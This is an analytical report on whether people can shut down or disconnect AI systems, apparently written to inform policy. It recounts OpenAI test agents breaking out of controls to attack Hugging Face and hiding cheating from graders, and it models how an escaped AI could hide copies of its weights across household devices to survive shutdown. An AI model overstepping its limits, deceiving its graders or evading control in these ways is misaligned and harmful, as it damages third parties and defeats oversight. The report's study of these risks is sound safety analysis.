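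The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall but complied. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within about a day, even one its developer says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody had to enter a data centre. But the method was crude, since an order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans.

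The suspension is much weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, because the developer cooperated and nothing suggests that the models tried to stay on. It also didn't remove the capability that had worried the government. Anthropic tested eight other models, including one of its own small ones, and says all of them could write the exploit that had appeared in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but suspending some models does not remove a capability that others still have.

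A developer can't withdraw a model this way once it has published the weights for anyone to download. An order about customers' access may also leave the developer's internal copies running. Such an order would have been useless against the agents that escaped OpenAI's controls a few weeks later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol. Some test tasks were probably impossible, and the agents went looking for the answers. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

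| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's internal network. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace the activity to a test but advise that they need not stop it. |
| 4–7 July | Agents' heavy use crashes the package server. OpenAI finds that they have taken it over, blocks the routes they used and resumes testing. |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the public internet and find Hugging Face users' credentials there. |
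| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, run code on 41 of its machines and download four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems. |
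| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops the tests. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the family of research models, then stops all training and use of the model responsible and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed. |

The dates come from OpenAI's report, except for the date of OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face, 16 July, which comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of how OpenAI found and stopped the agents therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

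OpenAI controlled the machines running the models and could have stopped the models at any point during the attack, but it didn't know they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face knew about the attack but couldn't switch off the attacker. The two companies did not realise that they were investigating the same incident until a week after the intrusion ended. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

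The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen credentials in someone's account on a third service. This made it harder for Hugging Face to trace the attack to OpenAI. But the models themselves stayed on machines that OpenAI controlled, so they were still easy to shut down. If the weights had been running on the other companies' machines, OpenAI's shutdown would not have stopped them.

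An attack like this also moves quickly. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that pace, the agents would take about 80 more actions during the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows its staff to rule out a false alarm. Half an hour is still far better than a week, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody can confirm that by rerunning the events of July with staff who don't know what is coming. The alert of 27 June did reach people who could have stopped the test, and they let it continue.

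The incident did not test an AI that resists shutdown. OpenAI found that some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. A misaligned AI trying to stay on would have had more than a week to move its weights elsewhere.

### Copies in many countries

In controlled tests, AI models have completed many of the steps involved in copying themselves to other machines, but the tests don't show that the copies could survive if people were trying to find and remove them. If copies did spread, no single developer, data-centre owner or government could switch them all off.

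Gruetzemacher proposes targeting the infrastructure that copies of an AI system need. He names five kinds that an advanced AI would depend on at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He describes three levels of response, and people would start with the one that does the least damage to everyone else. At the first level, a developer isolates a system or closes one facility. At the second, authorities shut down groups of data centres, disrupt networks and disable robots. At the third, they shut down power and production across whole regions, which he would reserve for imminent human disempowerment.

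Data centres, networks and power are the only targets of much use against an AI that is already spreading. Closing chip factories would work far too slowly, and disabling robots would do little because AI systems hardly depend on them yet.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from attacks. If several AI systems drive each other into a harmful spiral, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and people can reset it soon afterwards. If an AI is actively resisting, he would keep each measure in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone. He wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. That is the right default for an AI service, but a hospital or power station that relied on the service would need another way to keep operating.

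A hidden copy of the AI could undo a shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing their controls, the program reassembles the AI. He acknowledges that a large model running across home internet connections might be too slow to be useful. Storing the model on those devices is easier.

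Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the AI cuts them into 1,000 pieces and hides each piece on 20 different devices. It would need to get into 20,000 devices without anyone noticing. If people wiped half of those devices at random, the chance of losing all 20 copies of a given piece would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so all 1,000 pieces would survive about 999 times out of 1,000. The full set would survive slightly less than half the time if people wiped 70 per cent of the devices, and almost never if they wiped 80 per cent. People would therefore have to find most of the devices, though not all of them, and that share would rise if the AI hid more copies of each piece.

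Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. This is a serious gap because his plan works best during what he calls the self-exfiltration window, after a capable AI has escaped but before it has built up backups. OpenAI took a long time to find agents on its own computers, so people might not learn of an escape until that window has closed.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the switch into AI chips, which would stop working without a valid licence. Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge AI chips had the mechanism. It also wouldn't help with chips already sold without it.

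### The last resorts that RAND examined

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) considers three ways the United States could respond if it had to act alone and quickly against a rogue AI whose copies had already spread around the world. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

The most drastic way to switch off an AI system is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. But a single explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would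 take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere has to recover between pulses.

Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may have similar protection. The electricity grid might be damaged more than the chips. Damage to the grid could still stop the AI, but it would also severely hamper the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

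Shutting down the internet sounds more moderate. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Large network companies tell each other's equipment where to send traffic. If all the biggest ones withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of almost all of them, including many outside the United States.
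- **Shut down the address book.** The domain name system turns names such as a company's web address into numbers that computers can use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, when stored copies expired. But an AI could keep its own list of numbers.
- **Disconnect the cables.** Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents. There are over 600 active or planned cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

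Any of these would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and coordinate that work without the internet. Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown might disrupt an AI enough to be worthwhile, although he expects the AI to keep spreading. Such disruption seems plausible for an AI that has to move terabytes of data, but much less so for one that only needs to send short instructions to copies already in place.

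The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. The hunter could have the use of whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be stealing capacity wherever it could. But a hunter able to win might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options but stresses that they are highly speculative.

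He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is very important. His findings weaken the case for relying on a last-minute global switch, but they have little bearing on an AI that is still in one company's data centres. He suggests that authorities might simply cut the power to a known cluster of data centres.

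### What the law requires

The June suspension shows that the US government could already get a model switched off through export controls, at least when the developer obeyed. Anthropic said it supported the government having the power to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and suspend individual accounts. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

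Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, which investigators would want, so a shutdown would be reversible.

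The Secretary could give this order only after determining that an incident had occurred. The bill counts an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring as an incident, so the Secretary would not have to wait for casualties. But the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test and ended in another company's production systems, so lawyers could argue about whether it was an incident under the bill. The bill would also do little about people who run downloaded models without earning money from them.

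The AI Emergency Button Act and the proposed amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill bind nobody until legislators pass them. A state governor's order, such as the one Gavin Newsom of California issued in September, mainly directs the state's own agencies. The guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August is not binding. None of these measures can give a government physical access to a machine in a country that refuses to cooperate.

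### What to check before crediting a switch

The most useful thing to ask for is a list of every copy the switch would stop. It should include research versions, copies on rented cloud machines and backups, because OpenAI found another version of its research model nine days after linking its agents to the attack. If a developer has published the weights, or somebody has stolen them, the list can't be complete.

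The people responsible should also show that the AI can't reach the controls. An agent with an administrator's credentials might restore its own access or lock out the staff, but it can't close a breaker that has no connection to a computer. Those responsible should know what would restart when the power came back and who, before then, would remove any keys, accounts or programs the AI had left behind.

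Someone on duty needs the authority to switch off the AI without first proving what it is doing. The cost of a shutdown will affect whether that person uses the switch, and regular drills would show whether the equipment works. Outsiders also need a way to reach whoever controls the AI. Hugging Face needed this when agents attacked it, and a government would need it in a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the scenario Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated National Security Council in *Infinite Potential*.

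Finally, operators should measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the last copy stops. Ending a program takes seconds, but in July OpenAI shut down the last related model 21 days after the agents reached the public internet.

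## What disconnecting AI would cost and who would decide

People who can physically disconnect an AI system may still decide to leave it running. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has to weigh the danger from the system against the longer waits patients would face without it. If the harm from disconnecting AI keeps growing, people could remain physically able to disconnect it but never do so.

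### Why people might leave it on

In *Takeover Not Required*, an essay of 14 March 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Duncan Sabien argues that AI won't have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will hand them over willingly. MIRI wants developers to stop before they build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work.

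People will connect AI to critical infrastructure because it works. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. People soon come to expect savings like that and design new systems to rely on AI. They also tend to connect the best model they can get to anything that makes money or saves lives. A model powerful enough to threaten everyone would therefore probably be running much of the economy already.

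Competition discourages people from checking what the AI does. Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm earns far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

This example leaves out the occasional disaster. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm needed a rescue within days. If skipping the reviews earned a firm an extra $200 million a year, a loss like Knight's would wipe out more than two years of those extra earnings. But the careless firm would earn more until the loss came, and by then it might have driven the careful one out of business. A regulator could make every firm review its trades, although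 this wouldn't help against competitors abroad.

As people come to rely on AI, removing it becomes harder to defend. Sabien describes a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then adopts AI and saves 200. If the hospital later proposes to remove the AI, people will see this as killing 100 patients a week rather than as a return to what was once acceptable.

Finally, a large shutdown needs agreement. Sabien imagines researchers finding that turning off the internet for three days would avert a catastrophe. People could physically do it, but he thinks they would argue until it was too late, because no authority has the trust of both left and right, let alone of Europe, Russia and China. People would also argue about shutting down AI, because some experts would always say that one more step was safe. He concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a real option.

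That conclusion is too strong for anything smaller than a global shutdown. During mass protests in early 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for about five days by giving orders to a few providers, without needing a consensus. Sabien also wrote that nothing like an off switch existed for advanced AI, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed that a government could improvise one for a model hosted by its developer.

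### When turning the machines off amounts to suicide

The computer scientist Bill Joy introduced many readers to an earlier version of this argument in an essay for Wired (2000). He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with home-made bombs. The passage, which Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because machines made better ones. Eventually, people would no longer be able to make the decisions that kept society running, and would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy was appalled by Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning.

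The passage does not distinguish between two kinds of dependence. People may need machines because the machines produce so much, or because nobody else knows how to make the decisions. A country that lost a tenth of its output for a month would be poorer but would carry on. It might not be able to carry on for even a few hours without the machines if nobody else knew which power stations to run.

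*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how both kinds could grow. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. They first let it write emails, and eventually let it run departments and supply chains too complex for anyone to manage. Meanwhile they lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Armed forces would face the same problem, because a country that removed AI from its defences could not match one that kept it. This is one route to gradual disempowerment, and it can happen while people still control the switch.

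### Two minutes without electricity

Sabien supports his argument with a story from 1931. He writes that when Thomas Edison died, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and put lives at risk, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

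The core of this story is true. In *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, Hoover (1931) confirmed that people had suggested turning off the current at generating plants. He had looked into the idea and found that doing so would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed power. He instead asked people to put out their lights for one minute the following evening, and households across the country did, according to American Heritage's *The Greatest Inventor Dies*. Hoover did not mention two minutes, a public outcry or lost productivity.

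In Sabien's version of the story, opposition defeats the plan, which fits his claim that people could never agree on a shutdown. In Hoover's version, someone checked and found that people would die. This is good evidence of how dependent on electricity a country can become in 49 years, the time since Edison had opened his first power station in New York, but poor evidence of what people would do in an emergency, because nobody's safety depended on the tribute. Hoover also found a much less disruptive alternative, switching off the lamps, which left the pumps and hospital equipment running and took one day's notice and no compulsion.

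Sabien's claim that people are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931 seems exaggerated. Hoover believed that stopping the current even for an instant would kill someone, whereas Anthropic's customers got through the June suspension of Fable. They could still use other models, though, so their experience is weak evidence about losing every model at once.

### What a faulty update cost

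An accident in July 2024 gives a better idea of the harm caused by suddenly losing important software. CrowdStrike sells programs that watch companies' computers for intruders. According to its *Technical Details* (2024), it released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July that crashed Windows computers, and corrected it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

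People had to repair the crashed computers one by one, by hand, because correcting the update did not restore them. About 99 per cent of the affected software was running again by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* estimates that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives an average loss of $43.6 million per affected company, which implies that the outage hit about 124 of the 500. Those affected included all the airlines on the list and roughly three-quarters of the top banks and health-care organisations. Health care lost the most, at about $1.9 billion. Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide loss could reach $15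 billion, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion*.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals by probing their systems over the internet. The researchers detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including health records, scans and fetal monitoring. About 58 per cent of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The researchers could see that a service had stopped responding, but not whether staff had found a workaround or whether any patient was harmed.

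A $15 billion loss would be small for a government facing a serious threat. The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so the loss equals a little over an hour of output. If losses rose in proportion to the number of computers affected, crashing every Windows computer would cost more than $1.5 trillion, or about five days of output. That estimate could be too high, because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services, or too low, because in 2024 the companies whose computers crashed could still rely on suppliers whose computers worked.

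Disconnecting an AI system would be easier to handle than the CrowdStrike outage in some ways, since the computers would still work and officials might be able to give a day's warning. But CrowdStrike had a fix within hours, and nobody argued against using it, while people who disconnected an AI they no longer trusted might have to leave it off for months. Cyberattacks are a closer comparison, because staff have to check their systems before trusting them again. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a hospital that falls back on emergency procedures after an attack uses them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of $10 million.

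### How much depends on AI now

The outage showed how much organizations depend on computers, but most of those computers were doing ordinary work such as storing records and booking flights, so it doesn't indicate how many hospitals, banks and utilities would struggle without an AI model. To estimate that, a government would need to know which of them use AI for an essential function and how long each could manage without it.

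This kind of information is hard to get even for ordinary software. Tully and colleagues know of no public body, company or trade association that can track in near real time whether America's hospital systems are working. An official who had to decide at short notice whether to disconnect a widely used model would largely be guessing at how much harm it would cause.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation could have both the legal authority to stop an AI system and physical access to it, yet be unable to manage without it. The paper doesn't consider this inevitable. It argues that stopping the AI would be less disruptive if the organisation had independent fallback systems, staff who could still do the work themselves and tested procedures for switching to those fallbacks. It gives no data on how many organisations have these measures.

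Sabien points out that AI lowers the cost of switching software, which he treats as a reason for companies to keep adopting stronger models. It should also make it cheaper for a bank to disconnect a model it no longer trusts and replace it. But if the bank's only alternative is another AI model, a fault or an attack that affects both leaves the bank without a usable model.

### What would justify the cost, and to whom

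In the simplest case, people should disconnect an AI if pL > C, where p is the chance that the AI would do damage if left connected, L is the size of that damage, and C is the cost of disconnecting it.

Suppose an AI system would cause $3 trillion in damage if it went wrong, and disconnecting it would cost $15 billion, as much as the CrowdStrike outage. Any chance of that damage above 0.5 per cent would justify disconnection. If growing dependence on the AI raised the cost of disconnection to $300 billion, the chance would have to exceed 10 per cent. Officials who put the chance at 2 per cent would disconnect the AI in the first case and leave it running in the second.

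A partial shutdown could change their minds. If disconnecting the riskiest tenth of the AI's services cost $30 billion and removed 80 per cent of the danger, it would be worth doing at any chance above 1.25 per cent. Sabien makes shutdowns look expensive by comparing them to blackouts, such as New York's in 2003 and the Texas power crisis of 2021, in which he says some 700 people died. That figure is an estimate of excess deaths, and state officials counted 246. A deliberate blackout would be very hard to defend at either number, but people can disconnect an AI system without cutting power to homes.

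If the AI might kill everyone, disconnecting it is justified despite almost any damage that would follow, so Sabien's argument must depend on people disagreeing about p. Kaczynski's passage describes the other extreme, in which turning the machines off would do as much damage as leaving them on, so only near-certainty could justify turning them off.

How likely a disaster must be to justify disconnecting the AI also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose $5 billion of the $15 billion cost falls on the developer, a company worth $100 billion. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, however much damage the AI does. Disconnecting it would therefore be worthwhile for them only if the chance of disaster were at least 5 per cent, ten times the chance that would justify the shutdown for everyone together. This is a good reason to let a public official give the order.

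A rival country might act much sooner, because losing the AI would do it little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres, if they fear that it will dominate them or escape control. So the people who depend on an AI might not be the ones who decide whether to disconnect it. But sabotaging a project to build a more powerful AI is very different from bombing the data centres that serve another country's hospitals. If both countries used the same AI, the attacker would also suffer.

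Governments have accepted large economic losses when they believed the danger was serious. On 11 September 2001, US officials grounded all civil aircraft within hours, before they knew whether more hijackers were in the air. In 2020 many governments closed schools and businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, and Britain's output fell by about a fifth in one quarter. Japan's nuclear reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. After the accident they shut down one after another for inspection and stayed off, and by May 2012 none was running. Japan managed largely because it still had gas- and oil-fired power stations and could import more fuel for them.

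These cases are a serious problem for the claim that people never make such a sacrifice, but in each of them the danger had already killed people. Sabien's argument is much more convincing for an AI that has not yet hurt anyone than it would be after a failed attack that people could trace to an AI.

### Deciding without knowing who attacked

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise explored a crisis in which they couldn't tell. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants spent two hours playing members of the National Security Council's top committee and advising a fictional president.

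The participants first heard that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had hit other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to say whom they suspected, how the country should respond and how it could prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

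The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help. An AI could exploit this by trying to make its attack look Chinese.

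They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them more willing to take disruptive action. In every run they wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but doubted the government could do this on a large scale. They asked which infrastructure to unplug first and what the wider social and economic effects would be.

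This is weak evidence against Sabien's prediction of paralysis. The participants were willing to disconnect things before they knew who had attacked, but they had already heard about 26 deaths, and nobody had to live with the consequences of their advice. Some participants in every run also wanted to develop AI to defend against such attacks. A government that relied on AI to fight the attackers would have another reason not to switch everything off.

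### Signs that disconnection has become unaffordable

An early sign would be that organisations can't manage without AI for as long as they used to. The director of a hospital that can manage for a week can disconnect AI on a suspicion, but will want something close to proof if the hospital can manage for only ten minutes. Managers may also start cancelling planned tests of running without AI because they cost too much. If a company can't afford an hour's test on a quiet Sunday night, it can't afford to lose AI for an hour without warning on a Monday morning.

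Another is that the work may grow beyond what people could take back. Suppose a bank once had 20 clerks who each assessed ten loans a day, and it now uses AI to assess 20,000. Assessing that many without AI would take 2,000 clerks. The original 20 could handle only 1 per cent of the applications, and if they have left, the bank can't process any.

Changes in laws and contracts could also make an AI service harder to disconnect. Legislators might exempt it from shutdown orders because too many people rely on it, or customers might demand such heavy penalties for interruptions that no operator would risk shutting it down over a false alarm.

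The clearest sign would be a government leaving a widely used model running after learning of a dangerous fault in it, while the developer looked for a fix, because withdrawing the model would do too much harm. In June 2026, the US government was still willing to withdraw one.

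## Running infrastructure by hand when its computer controls fail

If a town disconnects an AI system that schedules its water pumps, or an attacker takes over the computers that control them, somebody has to run the pumps another way. When Ukrainian electricity companies faced this problem in December 2015, crews restored power within six hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. How well other operators could do the same depends on what a person can do with the equipment on site and how many sites need someone at once.

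### What a worker can operate without the control room

A waterworks that pumps from a well to a tank on a hill has roughly four layers of control. The bottom layer is the pump, motor, pipes and valves. A worker can close most valves with a handwheel, although the largest take a long time to wind shut.

The next layer is automatic protection, which stops the equipment from destroying itself. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and an overload switch cuts off a motor that draws too much current. On a power line, a protective relay measures the current and opens a breaker within about a tenth of a second of a fault. No person could react that fast, so crews who run equipment by hand still rely on automatic protection. A spring-loaded relief valve has no software for an attacker to change, but modern relays are small computers, often with a network connection, and an attacker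 who alters one may leave the line unprotected.

The local controller, a shoebox-sized industrial computer, sits above the protection. It starts the pump when the tank runs low, and can keep doing so if the link to the control room fails. If the controller itself fails, a worker can often bypass it using a switch on the pump's panel marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In the hand position, the start button connects directly to the motor's electrical starter. But at some newer sites, the switch only sends a signal to the controller, which then starts the motor. The two panels look the same, but the second doesn't let a worker bypass a controller that an attacker has corrupted.

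The top layer is the control room, where one operator may oversee dozens of sites. Engineers call its software SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition. Without it, each site runs on its local controller alone, and nobody can see the whole system. Workers can replace the control room with phone calls and site visits, but this is much slower and takes far more people. Control-room software often has its own "manual" setting, which lets the operator set a pump's speed, for example, instead of leaving it to the program, but the command still passes through the same computers.

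The time people have to act depends on how much the system stores. If a town's water tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town uses 200 an hour, a worker has ten hours to reach the pump. A power grid stores almost no energy. When a large power station stops without warning, the grid's frequency starts to fall at once, and other stations have to raise their output within seconds. At each station, a device called a governor does this in response to the turbine's speed, without instructions from the control room.

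People can control a simple waterworks almost entirely by hand. On a power grid, they can do the control room's work and much of the switching, but they still depend on working relays and governors.

### What AI has done against industrial controls

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the Anthropic model could not complete it. Both that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so their failures are weak evidence of how they would handle industrial equipment.

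The following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If it was 30 per cent, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas at a real plant the first failed attempt might alert someone.

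AISI's harder test of December 2026 simulated a well-protected office network, so it doesn't settle how later models would do against industrial equipment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into that network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test again had no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, the earlier models had got stuck on office computers in Cooling Tower, and the newest ones seem much better at getting past them.

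The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real controllers in its own laboratory, fitted out to resemble a factory. The models met all eight goals the company set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network into the part that controls the machinery. In another test, a model worked out that it could send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings. Booz Allen sells security services and designed the test, so the perfect score deserves some caution. The models also had to wait for a person's approval before anything moved.

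The most useful result for judging physical human control came from one run, in which a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote command to start a motor. The models often found another route when something blocked them, so one blocked command doesn't prove that the defence is reliable. But a setting that only someone standing at the machine can change gives people a form of control that doesn't depend on outwitting the AI. Neither AISI nor Booz Allen tested whether a crew could take over from local panels and keep a plant running during the attack.

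Outside the laboratory, AI has achieved less. In January 2026 an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude to explore the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, after breaking into it. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, analyzes more than 350 files from the intrusion. Without being told to look for industrial equipment, Claude identified a system that connected the office network to the plant's controls. Its attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it had little to gain from reporting that this one had failed.

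Claude did save the attacker time and expertise. WaterISAC, the US water industry's centre for sharing information about threats, reports in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that the attacker had shown no knowledge of industrial systems but was trying to get into one within hours of entering the office network. Attackers' ignorance has protected a lot of machinery until now. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found many recent attacks on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Few of the people who can send a command to a valve know which command will wreck the plant. A model that has read the engineering manuals could supply some of that knowledge.

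### How Ukrainian crews restored the power

On 23 December 2015 attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, all within 30 minutes, and opened breakers by remote control, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) reports that they opened breakers at more than 50 substations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes the attack using interviews with the companies' staff.

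The attackers expected the companies to respond, so they erased computers, disabled the devices that linked some substations to the control rooms, and scheduled the backup power to some servers to switch off. Thousands of fake calls kept customers from reporting the outage to one company, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, which trains security staff.

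Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again in three to six hours, according to SANS. The control software was still infected, so the companies ran their grids without it. Behr and Sobczak (2016), reporting for EnergyWire, attribute the quick recovery to manual controls that survived from Soviet times. SANS praised the crews but warned that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their grids this way.

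Suppose 50 substations have lost power and a crew of two needs about an hour to restore each one, including the drive. Ten crews, or 20 people, could restore them all in roughly five hours. Keeping someone at every substation afterwards would take far more people. A week has 168 hours, so covering one substation around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and covering all 50 takes 210. The companies might not have needed someone at every site all the time. But although power came back in hours, CISA reported two months later that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

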